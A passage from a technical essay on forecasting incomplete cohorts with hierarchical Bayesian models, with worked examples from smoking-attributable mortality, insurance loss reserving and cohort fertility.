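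*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) describes such a change in a linear algebra course. The final exam emphasised computation in spring 2025 and concepts in the autumn. Homework averages were above 90% in every class in both terms. The typical class average rose from about 79% to 85% in the midterm exam but fell from about 68% to 50% in the final. A model fitted to the spring cohort would probably have predicted better final exam results for the autumn cohort, and nothing in the first weeks' data would have indicated the drop.

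The meaning of a predictor can also change gradually. *Argus* (2026) examines a score that measures signs of language model use in students' programming homework. In spring 2020, when there was little such use to detect, the score had a weak positive correlation with exam results (0.16). By spring 2026, the correlation was about −0.52 for the two midterms and −0.31 for the final exam. A prior that weighted all those years equally would favour a coefficient much too close to zero for the newest cohort.

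## Smoking deaths: countries that have not reached their peak

After a population takes up cigarettes, the share of its deaths caused by smoking rises for decades, peaks and then falls. By 2015 most rich countries had passed the peak for men, but in most countries the share for women was still rising or levelling off. It is hard to tell from the rising part of a curve when the fall will start, so a forecaster has to use data from populations further along to estimate the rest. Li and Raftery (2019), in *Estimating and Forecasting the Smoking-Attributable Mortality Fraction for Both Genders Jointly*, did this with a hierarchical model of over 60 countries, with countries in place of cohorts. They also tested the model without pooling across countries.

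### The measure and its curve

The smoking-attributable fraction is the proportion by which deaths would fall if nobody had been exposed to smoking. If p is the share of people who smoke, and r is a smoker's risk of dying divided by a non-smoker's, then

fraction = p(r − 1) / (p(r − 1) + 1)

If 40% of people smoke and smoking doubles the risk of death, the fraction is 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%.

Few countries have smoking records that go back far enough, so Li and Raftery infer p from deaths, using the Peto–Lopez method. It compares a country's lung cancer death rate with the rates among smokers and non-smokers in a large American study that began in 1982. A rate halfway between the two implies that half the population is exposed. The method then applies the study's relative risks to other causes of death, halving the excess risk for most of them to allow for other differences between smokers and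 non-smokers.

The fraction follows a double logistic curve, which is one S-shaped rise minus a later one:

g(t) = k / (1 + exp(−a₁(t − 1950 − a₂))) − k / (1 + exp(−a₃(t − 1950 − a₂ − a₄)))

Here t is the calendar year. The rise is steepest about a₂ years after 1950, and the fall is steepest about a₄ years later. The parameters a₁ and a₃ control how fast the curve rises and falls, and k is an upper limit on the peak.

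### Four levels, and a link between men and women

The model has four levels:

1. The estimated fraction for each country, sex and year is the true fraction plus measurement error, which is larger in countries with poorer death records.
2. The true fraction follows a random walk around the curve, changing each year by the change in the curve plus a random step: hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + g(t) − g(t − 1) + εₜ.
3. Each country's curve parameters come from common distributions.
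4. The means and most of the spreads of those distributions have priors of their own, and the data from all countries together estimate them.

Women usually took up smoking later than men, so the model sets a₂ for a country's women to the men's a₂ plus a gap that varies between countries around a common mean. Men and women share one distribution for a₄, the time from rise to fall, because very few countries had seen a decline among women by 2015. The other parameters have separate distributions for each sex.

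Apart from the link in timing, the model draws the parameters independently, so an unusually steep rise in a country's curve does not make its forecast fall steeper. It could in a model that estimated the correlation between the early and late parts of a curve.

### American women, forecast from data before 2000

The fraction for American women peaked at about 23% around 2005, so a forecaster in 2000 would have seen only the rise. The table shows two curves with invented parameters that fit such a rise almost equally well. Curve A has k = 30%, a₁ = a₃ = 0.1, a₂ = 35 and a₄ = 40. Curve B has k = 26%, a₁ = 0.105, a₂ = 33, a₃ = 0.1 and a₄ = 80.

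| Curve | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2015 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4% | 11.0% | 17.8% | 22.3% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| B | 5.3% | 11.0% | 17.6% | 22.2% | 24.9% | 24.9% | 20.4% |

Up to 2000 the curves differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, so data on American women alone could hardly distinguish them, but by 2030 they differ by 14 points.

Other populations provide the missing information. Li and Raftery centre their prior for the mean of a₄ on about 38 years, with a typical standard deviation between countries of about 19. If those figures are right, an a₄ of 40 years is about 11 times as probable as one of 80, so the model gives curve A much more weight.

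Two methods without a built-in peak did badly on this example. A flexible spline curve continued the rise, and its whole 95% interval missed the observations after 2000. A structural time series model, which combines a changing trend with autocorrelated errors, covered the observations, but its interval was unrealistically wide. The hierarchical model's median forecast followed the general trend reasonably well. With data up to 2015, it forecasts a fraction of 2.7% for American women in 2050, with a 95% interval from 0% to 9.3%.

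### The same model with and without pooling

Li and Raftery repeated the test for all countries with enough data. They fitted the models to data up to 2000, 2005 or 2010 and forecast the remaining years to 2015, for 63, 66 and 66 countries respectively. They compared the full hierarchical model with the spline, the structural time series, a forecast that repeats the last observed value, and a version of the hierarchical model without its fourth level, which doesn't use one country's data to estimate another's curve.

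The next table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, followed by the share of outcomes inside the 80% intervals.

| Data up to | Sex | Pooled curve | Unpooled curve | Time series | Spline | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Women | 1.1 (81%) | 1.2 (88%) | 1.2 (79%) | 1.6 (48%) | 1.5 |
| 2000 | Men | 1.6 (65%) | 1.8 (84%) | 1.6 (85%) | 1.8 (59%) | 1.7 |
| 2005 | Women | 1.0 (80%) | 1.1 (88%) | 1.1 (77%) | 1.4 (44%) | 1.2 |
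| 2005 | Men | 1.1 (72%) | 1.0 (85%) | 1.3 (83%) | 1.4 (54%) | 1.4 |
| 2010 | Women | 0.7 (83%) | 0.8 (88%) | 0.8 (80%) | 1.0 (42%) | 0.9 |
| 2010 | Men | 0.7 (78%) | 0.7 (86%) | 0.8 (85%) | 0.8 (58%) | 1.0 |

Pooling changed the typical error by at most 0.2 points. It changed the intervals more, as seen in their half-widths and the CRPS (lower is better), both in percentage points.

| Data up to | Sex | 80% half-width, pooled | 80% half-width, unpooled | CRPS, pooled | CRPS, unpooled |
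|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Women | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 2000 | Men | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 2005 | Women | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 2005 | Men | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2010 | Women | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 2010 | Men | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

For women, pooling narrowed the intervals by 14% to 29%. The unpooled intervals had been slightly too wide, and the pooled ones had almost exactly the right coverage. The CRPS improved by 6% to 11%. These results support Li and Raftery's explanation that sharing information helps when the data cover only part of a country's curve.

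For men, pooling made the intervals too narrow. With data up to 2000, the pooled model's 80% intervals contained 65% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 84%, whereas the unpooled model's intervals contained 84% and 95%. Even if each of the 63 countries counted as one independent observation, correct 80% intervals would have coverage this low less than 1% of the time. Such low coverage would be less surprising if countries shared errors. The test also scores every held-out year, whereas Susmann and Alkema's test scores one point per country.

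Pooling improved the CRPS for men in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, at all three cut-offs, by 13% with data up to 2000. For men elsewhere, it worsened the CRPS at all three, by 3% to 8%. The rise and fall is clearer in OECD countries, and the common distributions may have pulled the other countries towards a pattern that fitted them less well. Separate distributions for the two groups might help, as they did for pitchers and other baseball players.

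The comparison tests only the effect of sharing parameter values, because both versions assume that the fraction will rise, peak and fall. That assumption also comes from countries further along, but over 15 years even it improved forecasts for women very little. With data up to 2000, the structural time series had a CRPS of 0.83, against 0.82 for the pooled curve. In many countries the fraction for women had still not peaked when the test ended in 2015. The large differences between curves like A and B come later, so the test provides little evidence about forecasts for 2050.

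### Do the countries share a curve?

Li and Raftery tested the model on a country only if its data for men had more than ten yearly observations, had at least one fraction above 5%, and fit the double logistic curve reasonably well (an R² above 0.5). This left 69 of 127 countries and regions. The rule used data up to 2015, including the years held out for testing, so it could exclude a country because its later data departed from the curve. The results therefore don't measure how well the model forecasts such countries.

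The priors also came from data up to 2015, but this probably mattered less. When Li and Raftery moved the centre of the prior for a₄ from 38 years to 20, the test results barely changed.

*Similarities and Differences Between Sexes and Countries in the Mortality Imprint* (Janssen, 2020) provides separate evidence for the shape. It examined 34 countries with low mortality and found a clear rise and fall among men in all but Bulgaria. The height of the peak varied much more, from 16% in Sweden to 44% in Russia. Data from other countries can therefore give a forecaster good evidence that a peak will come, but much weaker evidence of how high it will be.

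Fewer countries had data on women that covered enough of the curve to inform forecasts. In Janssen's data, only nine of the 34 countries had a credible peak for women by 2014, on average 24 years after the peak for men. Li and Raftery based their prior for this gap on 19 countries where both sexes had levelled off by 2015, and centred it on 12 years. Countries with short gaps are more likely to have levelled off for both sexes by then, which biases the prior towards short gaps. In the north-western European countries where women had not yet peaked, Janssen found that the gap was already at least 36 years on average. The hierarchical model also uses the rising curves from such countries, which should correct some of the bias.

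Janssen notes that late starters may be able to introduce effective prevention earlier in their epidemics and so have lower peaks. If so, they are not exchangeable with early starters, and a common distribution dominated by early starters will forecast too many deaths for them. An analyst could include the epidemic's start date as a predictor of k, but would need enough late starters past their peak to estimate the relationship.

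The model leaves out China and India, two countries where such forecasts matter most. Their lung cancer records cover only selected regions, and the Peto–Lopez method is unreliable where many lung cancers have other causes, such as smoke from coal stoves. Among Chinese men, current smoking fell from 64% in 1990 to 50.5% in 2020, according to *Estimating smoking-attributable lung cancer mortality in Chinese adults from 2000 to 2020*. But the share of deaths attributable to smoking among Chinese men aged 40 to 79 rose from 11% in the 1990s to 18% in 2006–14, according to studies cited by Li and Raftery.

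### Birth cohorts and later forecasts

The all-age fraction combines people born decades apart. In *Smoking epidemic in Europe in the 21st century*, Janssen, El Gewily and Bardoutsos criticise the model for ignoring birth cohorts. They argue that smoking deaths are already declining from one recent cohort to the next, and that a model that ignores this decline can forecast peaks too high and too late. Earlier research reviewed in *Smoking and inequalities in mortality in 11 European countries* also found strong cohort effects and little evidence of period effects.

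Janssen and colleagues used an age-period-cohort model to forecast the fraction of deaths attributable to smoking in 29 European countries up to 2100. They forecast earlier peaks than Li and Raftery did for women in most of these countries. But they tested their method only on men in the Netherlands and Denmark, using data up to 1975. It predicted the year and height of the peak accurately, then underestimated the fraction from about 2000. Death records since 2015 could now show which forecasts for women were more accurate.

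Their method also borrows information across countries, but through fixed limits instead of a common distribution. The highest fractions seen among Danish women serve as a ceiling for women everywhere, and an assumed minimum smoking rate of 5% sets a floor. The method produced no realistic long-term forecast for women in eight countries, including Spain and Russia. The floor was higher than many past fractions, which made it especially hard to apply to women early in the epidemic.

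A hierarchical model can also include birth cohorts. *Accounting for Smoking in Forecasting Mortality and Life Expectancy* (Li and Raftery, 2019) models the fraction for men at each age as an age effect multiplied by a cohort effect. The cohort effects follow a double logistic curve. A table of ages by birth years has the same empty corner as the society's renewal table, because recent cohorts have not yet reached old age. The method improved life expectancy forecasts in tests on held-out data, but it sets the fraction to zero below age 40, so by 2015 it could not use deaths among people born after about 1975.

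### Policy and new nicotine products

Li and Raftery suggest using their forecast as a baseline that assumes current trends in health and tobacco control continue. If a new policy made deaths fall faster, the random steps would absorb the first departures from the curve. Each updated forecast would start from the right level but continue at nearly the old rate of decline until there were enough data to change the curve's parameters.

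Adding smoking rates or taxes to the model might not solve this, because the analyst would then have to forecast those too. Some later work uses scenarios instead. *Forecasting smoking deaths to 2050* (2023) covers 204 countries under a reference scenario and several alternatives. *A compartmental model for smoking dynamics in Italy* divides the population into never, current and former smokers, so an analyst can change how many people start or quit and calculate the effect on deaths.

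New nicotine products pose a further problem because the Peto–Lopez method estimates exposure from lung cancer. If a product damaged the heart but rarely caused lung cancer, the method would miss most of the deaths it caused. If smokers switched to it, the estimated fraction of deaths attributed to smoking could fall faster than total deaths from nicotine products.

Trends in smoking deaths follow trends in smoking by about 30 to 40 years, according to Janssen and colleagues. Teenagers who took up vaping instead of cigarettes in 2020 would therefore have little effect on the fraction of deaths due to smoking before 2050. Forecasts up to that year depend mainly on people who had started smoking by 2015 and on how many of them quit.

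## Insurance claims: accident years with one or two payments on record

An accident year is the cohort of all accidents that happen in one year under an insurer's policies. The insurer pays for them over a long period. A garage may repair a car within months, but medical bills from the same crash can arrive for years, and an injured worker may draw benefits for decades. The money set aside for these future payments, called the reserve, is typically the largest liability on an insurer's balance sheet. Sriram and Shi (2019), in *A new perspective from a Dirichlet model for forecasting outstanding liabilities*, cite inadequate reserves as the most common contributor to insurers' failures. The newest accident year has only one year of payments on record, and most of its payments are still to come.

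### The chain-ladder method

Actuaries arrange payments in the same triangular layout as the society's renewal table. The figures below are cumulative payments, in thousands of dollars, for one American insurer's workers' compensation policies, which cover injuries at work. They are the last five rows of a ten-year triangle from Guszcza (2012), *Borrowing Strength*.

| Accident year | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
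|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 193 | 423 | 589 | 661 | 713 |
| 1994 | 142 | 361 | 463 | 533 | |
| 1995 | 160 | 312 | 408 | | |
| 1996 | 131 | 352 | | | |
| 1997 | 122 | | | | |

The chain-ladder method estimates how much cumulative payments grow from each age to the next. From the first year to the second, the factor is

(423 + 361 + 312 + 352) / (193 + 142 + 160 + 131) = 1,448 / 626 = 2.313

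The later factors are 1.332, 1.135 and 1.079. Multiplying the 1997 payments of 122 by all four factors gives a forecast of 460 after five years. In the full triangle, the factors up to the tenth year multiply to 4.72, so the forecast for 1997 is 122 × 4.72, or 576.

Suppose the insurer had settled one claim of $40,000 in December 1997 instead of January 1998. First-year payments would have been 162, and the ten-year forecast would have been 765. The earlier settlement would add 189 to the forecast without changing what the insurer eventually pays. First-year payments can also be a poor guide to later totals in the real data. Payments in the first year were 22% higher for the 1995 accidents than for the 1996 accidents, but after two years the 1996 total was 13% higher.

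The chain-ladder method applies the same growth factors to all accident years, which is complete pooling, but estimates each year's level only from that year's own payments, which is no pooling.

### Bornhuetter–Ferguson and credibility

The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method makes the forecast less sensitive to early payments. The actuary starts with an expected final loss, usually the premium multiplied by an expected loss ratio (losses as a share of premiums). The ratio often comes from outside the triangle, for example from an industry benchmark. If η is the share of losses that the insurer has normally paid by this age, then

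forecast = paid so far + (1 − η) × expected loss

For the 1997 accidents, η is 1/4.72, or 21%, and the premium was 976. The nine older years have an average loss ratio of about 62%, so the expected loss is 605 and the forecast is 599. The early settlement of 40 would raise this forecast by 40, not by 189.

Payments so far equal η times the chain-ladder forecast, so the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method is also a weighted average, with weight η on the chain-ladder forecast and 1 − η on the expected loss. Verrall's *A Bayesian Generalized Linear Model for the Bornhuetter-Ferguson Method of Claims Reserving* shows that the method is closely related to a Bayesian model. But η depends only on how fast the insurer usually pays, not on how much accident years differ or how accurately a first payment predicts the final loss.

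Actuaries had a weight that uses both quantities long before hierarchical models were common. The first workers' compensation laws left insurers to set premiums without any data. In 1918 A. W. Whitney proposed averaging a policyholder's own claims with those of similar policyholders, and leaving the weight partly to judgement. In 1950, when statistics textbooks had little use for prior knowledge, Arthur Bailey described actuaries' practice as "an organized revolt against discarding all prior knowledge". Hans Bühlmann derived the weight from the data's variances in 1967. With n observations of a policyholder, the weight on the policyholder's own average is

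Z = n / (n + k), where k = σ² / τ²

This is the shrinkage weight from the two-level model. Multiplying the top and bottom of τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) by n/τ² gives n / (n + k), where k = σ²/τ². For the society, k is 156 members, so with n = 25 the weight is 25 / (25 + 156), which is again 0.14.

For an accident year, the variance form of the weight is easier to use. The older years' loss ratios in Guszcza's triangle have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Growth factors vary from year to year, so a chain-ladder forecast from one payment typically has an error of about 10%, or 6 points of loss ratio. The weight on the chain-ladder forecast is therefore about 12² / (12² + 6²), or 80%. This is only approximate because eight of the nine loss ratios are forecasts, but it is far above 21%.

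| Method | Weight on chain ladder | Forecast if first-year payments are 122 | Forecast if they are 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain ladder | 100% | 576 | 765 |
| Credibility weight | 80% | 582 | 733 |
| Bornhuetter–Ferguson | 21% | 599 | 639 |
| Expected loss only | 0% | 605 | 605 |

Bornhuetter–Ferguson gives the better forecast if the extra 40 is just an early settlement, but its forecast rises too little if the 40 reflects a bad year for accidents.

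Sriram and Shi derive a similar weight from their model. It is the squared coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the final loss, divided by the squared coefficient of variation of the payments so far. The chain-ladder forecast is a constant times the payments so far, so the two have the same coefficient of variation. If the forecast equals the final loss plus independent noise with variance v, the weight reduces to τ² / (τ² + v).

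### A growth curve for each insurer

Zhang, Dukic and Guszcza (2012), in *A Bayesian non-linear model for forecasting insurance loss payments*, replace the separate growth factors with a smooth curve and share information between insurers. As Guszcza sets out the model, the expected cumulative payments of insurer k for accident year i at age t are

μᵢₖ(t) = pᵢₖ × γᵢₖ × G(t), where G(t) = t^ωₖ / (t^ωₖ + θₖ^ωₖ)

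Here p is the premium, γ is the final loss ratio, and G, a log-logistic curve, is the share of the final loss paid by age t. The insurer has paid half of it by age θ, and ω controls how steeply the curve rises. The parameters vary as follows:

- The loss ratios of an insurer's accident years vary around that insurer's own mean, on a log scale.
- The insurers' mean loss ratios and curve parameters vary around industry means, and the model estimates the correlations between them.
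- Actual payments depart from the curve, and part of each departure carries over to the next age.

A new accident year therefore takes its curve entirely from the insurer's older years, while partial pooling determines its level.

In *An Application of Bayesian Analysis in Forecasting Insurance Loss Payments*, Zhang fits an early version of the model to workers' compensation data from ten large insurers. The average loss ratio was 69%. Loss ratios varied about twice as much between insurers as between accident years, so an insurer's own history is a better guide to its newest year than the industry average.

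Zhang hid the latest calendar year and forecast its payments. The 50% intervals contained 57% of outcomes and the 95% intervals contained 95%. For the four insurers with data on later payments, coverage fell to 40% and 81%. This shortfall is large, but four insurers are weak evidence, especially since errors within an accident year persist. An error in an insurer's curve could cause the shortfall, because it affects all the insurer's accident years and can grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

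The choice of curve matters most beyond the last observed age. For the triangle above, Guszcza also fitted a Weibull curve, G(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/θ)^ω), which implies that about 2% of the final loss is still unpaid after ten years. A log-logistic curve with ω = 1.3 and θ = 21 months follows the observed pattern about equally well, but leaves 10% unpaid. On about $12 million of losses over ten accident years, the difference is about $1.1 million, compared with a chain-ladder reserve of $1.5 million. In Zhang's results for the ten insurers, 27% of the total reserve was for payments after the ninth year, and none of the data used for fitting went beyond that age.

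The hierarchical model may not change the central forecast much. In *A Credible Approach to Reserving* (Guszcza, 2013), a Bayesian growth-curve model for a single insurer gives a median ten-year reserve of 1,519, against 1,543 from the chain ladder. The Bayesian model's main advantage is that it gives a full probability distribution for the reserve.

### When more history makes forecasts worse

Sriram and Shi tested forecasts of workers' compensation losses for 139 large American insurers. Their model describes the shares of an accident year's final loss paid at each age with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution for proportions that add up to 1. They first fitted it by maximum likelihood, which estimates each accident year's level from its own payments and gives almost the same central forecasts as the chain ladder. They compared the model's forecasts with those from Thomas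 Mack's version of the chain ladder, which adds standard errors.

Both models were fitted to payments up to 2006 for accident years 1997 to 2006, and then again with eight older accident years added. They forecast each accident year's loss ratio after ten years. The table gives the root mean squared error and the average length of the 95% intervals, both in percentage points of premium. The 2006 accident year had one year of payments on record, and 2005 had two.

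| Accident year | Model | Accident years used | Typical error | Coverage | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Dirichlet | 10 | 22 | 87% | 44 |
| 2006 | Dirichlet | 18 | 34 | 87% | 48 |
| 2006 | Chain ladder | 10 | 22 | 83% | 58 |
| 2006 | Chain ladder | 18 | 24 | 86% | 74 |
| 2005 | Dirichlet | 10 | 12 | 81% | 21 |
| 2005 | Dirichlet | 18 | 17 | 74% | 22 |
| 2005 | Chain ladder | 10 | 12 | 87% | 19 |
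| 2005 | Chain ladder | 18 | 13 | 79% | 41 |

With ten accident years of data, the typical error was almost half as large for the year with two payments as for the year with one. None of the intervals reached 95% coverage. Adding older accident years increased the errors, most of all for the Dirichlet model. Sriram and Shi suggest that many insurers had changed how they operated, so the older payment patterns no longer applied. In a goodness-of-fit test, the Dirichlet model was acceptable for 112 of the 139 insurers with ten accident years of data, but for only 76 with 18 years. Both models use one payment pattern for all accident years, so the analyst can only include or exclude the older years. A hierarchical model could let the pattern vary and give the older years less influence.

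The hierarchical version in the study pools levels instead of patterns, drawing each accident year's final loss ratio from a uniform distribution between zero and an upper limit estimated from all the years. Sriram and Shi applied it to one insurer, with and without a tail constraint. Under the constraint, the expected share of the final loss still unpaid after ten years must be at least 19%, a figure based on industry studies. The next table shows how many of the nine incomplete accident years ended inside their 95% intervals, along with the error and interval length for 2006 in points.

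| Version | Accident years used | Outcomes inside | Error, 2006 | Interval length, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 10 | 6 of 9 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| Hierarchical | 10 | 1 of 9 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Hierarchical, tail constraint | 10 | 3 of 9 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Maximum likelihood | 18 | 8 of 9 | 1.3 | 13.2 |
| Hierarchical | 18 | 5 of 9 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Hierarchical, tail constraint | 18 | 8 of 9 | 2.7 | 11.5 |

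The hierarchical model without the constraint made the 2006 intervals less than half as long but hardly changed the errors. Sriram and Shi attribute the shorter intervals to learning across accident years, but the coverage shows that the extra precision was false. They consider the constrained version with 18 accident years the best, since it matched the coverage of maximum likelihood with somewhat shorter intervals. The evidence for the constraint is thin because they tried it on only one insurer, which had sold this kind of insurance in one region for over a century under stable rules. The longer history helped for that insurer but made forecasts worse across the 139. A ten-year triangle also has no data beyond the tenth year, so the 19% has to come from outside the triangle.

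### Two hundred triangles and their outcomes

In *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models, 2nd Edition*, Meyers (2019) tested whether standard reserving models are calibrated across many insurers. The test used 200 American triangles, 50 from each of four lines of insurance, with data up to 1997, and took the outcomes from later annual statements. For each triangle, Meyers calculated the percentile of the actual total loss in the model's forecast distribution (the PIT value multiplied by 100).

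The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between the observed spread of percentiles and the even spread expected from a calibrated model. With 200 independent triangles, the statistic for a calibrated model would exceed 9.6 only 5% of the time. Meyers tested the models on paid losses and on incurred losses, which also include claims adjusters' estimates of what the insurer still owes on known claims.

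| Model | Data | Largest gap | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mack's chain ladder | Incurred | 15.4 | Forecasts too narrow |
| Bayesian cross-classified | Incurred | 11.9 | Forecasts too narrow |
| Mack's chain ladder | Paid | 23.1 | Forecasts too high |
| Bootstrap Poisson | Paid | 24.1 | Forecasts too high |
| Bayesian cross-classified | Paid | 25.5 | Forecasts too high |

The bootstrap model measures uncertainty by repeatedly refitting a regression to resampled data. The cross-classified model gives each accident year and each age its own parameter. It is Bayesian, but its priors are so wide that it barely pools accident years. It failed the test on both kinds of data. For one insurer's paid losses, it gave the newest accident year a standard deviation equal to 35% of the forecast, compared with 19% for the year with two years of payments and 12% for the year with three.

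Meyers then developed models with features that the standard ones lack. One allows the results of successive accident years to be correlated. Another, the changing settlement rate model, allows claim settlement to speed up or slow down over time. *A Case Study* (Meyers, 2019) reports that the percentiles from the settlement rate model are uniformly distributed over the 200 triangles. This suggests that the paid triangles already contained signs of a change in settlement speed, but the standard models could not use them.

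The results warrant caution, partly because Meyers developed and tested the new models on the same database. Meyers calls for tests on data from other periods. The selection also favoured insurers whose premiums and use of reinsurance had been fairly stable. Almost all the models failed the Anderson–Darling test, which is more sensitive to the extremes of the distribution, and an insurer needs those extremes to be accurate to estimate its risk of insolvency.

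### Priors for growth factors and combinations of models

Investors can now buy securities whose returns depend on an insurer's future claims. To price them, an analyst must forecast both the later payments of existing accident years and accident years that have not begun. To do this, Haines, Goold and Shoun (2025), in *A Bayesian workflow for securitizing casualty insurance risk*, model how loss ratios change from one accident year to the next, use industry data to set priors for individual portfolios, and compare models on future accident years.

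They recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting the model, because priors that look reasonable one by one can have absurd consequences together. Their introductory example gives the logarithm of each growth factor a standard normal prior, so a single factor has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.2. But a ten-year triangle has nine factors, and the logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of √9, or 3. The prior's 95% interval for the tenth-year total therefore runs from 1/360 of the first-year payments to 360 times as much. In Guszcza's triangle the multiple was 4.72. Older triangles from similar insurers can supply a much tighter prior, which matters most at late ages, where few accident years have data.

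A model's structure may also need to change as an accident year ages. Early growth is large and irregular, so a separate factor for each age works well, but later growth is small and data are scarce, so a smooth curve is more stable. Actuaries often choose the switching age by hand. A hidden Markov model instead treats the phase of development as an unobserved state and estimates the probability of switching, so the forecast includes uncertainty about when the switch happens.

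When several models are plausible, Haines and colleagues combine their forecasts by stacking, which chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best average log score on held-out data. Suppose model A gives seven held-out outcomes a density of 0.08 each and another three 0.01 each, while model B gives the seven 0.04 each and the three 0.05 each. Either model alone has a total log score of about −31.5. The best combination gives A a weight of 57.5% and scores −30.2, because each model gives a higher density than the other to some of the outcomes.

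Bayesian model averaging instead weights models by their posterior probabilities, given the data used to fit them. Haines and colleagues point out that with unlimited data it puts all the weight on the model with the best in-sample fit, even if a combination would forecast better. Hierarchical stacking lets the weights vary between groups, such as young and mature accident years, and partially pools them. This could suit claims data, since a model that forecasts well from eight payments may forecast badly from one. But the weights depend on the held-out outcomes, so if the test years had low inflation, stacking can favour a model that fails when inflation rises.

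### Shocks that hit every accident year

A calendar year runs diagonally through the triangle and crosses each accident year at a different age. If the insurer changes how it handles claims, the whole latest diagonal changes.

Suppose the insurer in the five-year triangle had cleared a backlog of claims in 1997, so that every figure on the last diagonal was 10% higher but final losses were the same. The chain-ladder method would multiply these higher payments by growth factors that are also higher, because each factor includes a figure from that diagonal. The five-year forecast would rise from 460 to 613, or 33%, for the 1997 accidents, and by 27% for the four incomplete accident years together. The older years make the error worse because their latest payments make losses appear to grow faster than before.

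Inflation has the opposite effect if it rises after the forecast. Past growth factors include past inflation, so the chain ladder carries it forward. If claim costs increased by an extra 5% a year, the remaining payments on the 1997 accidents over the next nine years would be about 15% higher than forecast. Every other incomplete accident year would also cost more than expected. Data from other insurers would give little protection, because the same inflation affects them.

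For the insurer Sriram and Shi chose, the maximum likelihood forecasts with ten accident years of data were too high for all eight years from 1999 to 2006. A fault in the shared payment pattern is a more natural explanation than eight independent errors in the same direction. The paid chain-ladder forecasts in Meyers's test were also too high for all four lines combined, and the largest gap, 44.6, was for personal car insurance. All the outcomes came from the same years after 1997, so a common change in payments could have affected many insurers. The 200 triangles may therefore provide far fewer than 200 independent tests.

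Comparing paid with incurred losses can help detect a change in settlement speed. Faster settlement raises payments along the latest diagonal but should have less effect on incurred losses, which already include estimates for open claims. Inflation is harder to isolate, because the data cannot separate steady trends by age, period and cohort. The first edition of Meyers's monograph *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models* included a trend by payment year. The second edition drops the first edition's models of year-by-year payments, after further attempts failed to produce one that passed the calibration test.

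An analyst who cannot forecast a shock can still allow for one by adding a random calendar-year effect to the model. Suppose the reserves for J accident years are equal in size, each has an independent error with standard deviation s, and all share an error with standard deviation c. The relative error of the total reserve is then

√(s²/J + c²)

With ten accident years and an s of 10%, the typical error is 3.2% if c is zero and 5.9% if c is 5%. Adding accident years reduces only the part of the error that comes from s. To estimate c, the analyst needs data from many calendar years, including some in which inflation or claims handling changed sharply.

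## Cohort fertility: women who are still having children

A cohort's completed fertility rate is the average number of children that women born in one year have by the end of their childbearing years. Nobody can calculate it until those women are well into their forties. The series in Our World in Data's *Completed cohort fertility rate* (2025), for example, stops at women born in 1974. Forecasters often stop counting at age 44, because few births come later. If θ(c, a) is the average number of births per woman at age a among women born in year c, the completed rate is

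CFR(c) = θ(c, 15) + θ(c, 16) + … + θ(c, 44)

News reports usually quote the total fertility rate instead, which adds up the birth rates of women at every age in a single calendar year. It falls when women postpone births, even if they go on to have as many. In Sweden it dropped from 2.14 in 1990 to 1.51 in 1999, yet cohort fertility was unaffected, as Hellstrand, Nisén and colleagues (2020) point out in *Not just later, but fewer*.

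A table of birth rates by cohort and age has the same empty corner as the society's renewal table, but the timing of births can change as well as their number. Czech women born in 1980 had had an average of 0.81 children by 2009, while those born in 1960 had an average of 2.03 over their lifetimes (Schmertmann, Zagheni and colleagues, 2012, *Bayesian Forecasting of Cohort Fertility*). Czech women used to have their children young, so a forecaster had to work out whether the younger women were having fewer children or only having them later.

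### Penalties for implausible forecasts

The model that Schmertmann and colleagues published in 2014 covers 30 ages and the 40 cohorts born from 1956 to 1995, or 1,200 rates for each country. Its prior is based on 469 complete schedules (lists of a cohort's rates from age 15 to 44) from many countries, for women born between 1900 and 1949.

A principal component analysis reduces these schedules to three basic age patterns, which together account for more than 95% of the variation around the average rate at each age. Changing the amount of the first pattern mainly raises or lowers the number of children, the second moves births to later or earlier ages, and the third spreads them over a wider or narrower range of ages. The prior then makes a set of rates less probable if

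- a cohort's schedule is hard to reproduce by combining the three patterns;
- the rate at some age differs from the previous cohort's rate at that age;
- the rate at some age departs from the trend over the previous five cohorts.

The last two conditions correspond to the two common ways of extrapolating birth rates, which Schmertmann and colleagues call freezing the rate and freezing the slope. Each condition becomes a penalty π, based on squared departures and scaled by how large such departures were in the historical data. The logarithm of the prior probability is

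constant − ½ Σ wⱼπⱼ

There are 90 penalties, one for each of the 30 incomplete cohorts and two for each age. Because the penalties overlap, Schmertmann and colleagues adjust the weights wⱼ until the expected size of each penalty under the prior matches its historical average. No penalty applies to the level of fertility, so the model allows a cohort to have more or fewer children than any before it.

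The Czech forecasts show how the penalties work together. Birth rates had been falling at age 25 and rising at 30. If these trends continued in a straight line to women born in 1995, the rate at 25 would be below the 1st percentile of all rates ever recorded at that age and the rate at 30 would be near the 90th percentile for its age, which would be a very unusual schedule. The model instead forecasts fairly stable rates at 25, a reversal of the rise at 30 and a slower rise at 35.

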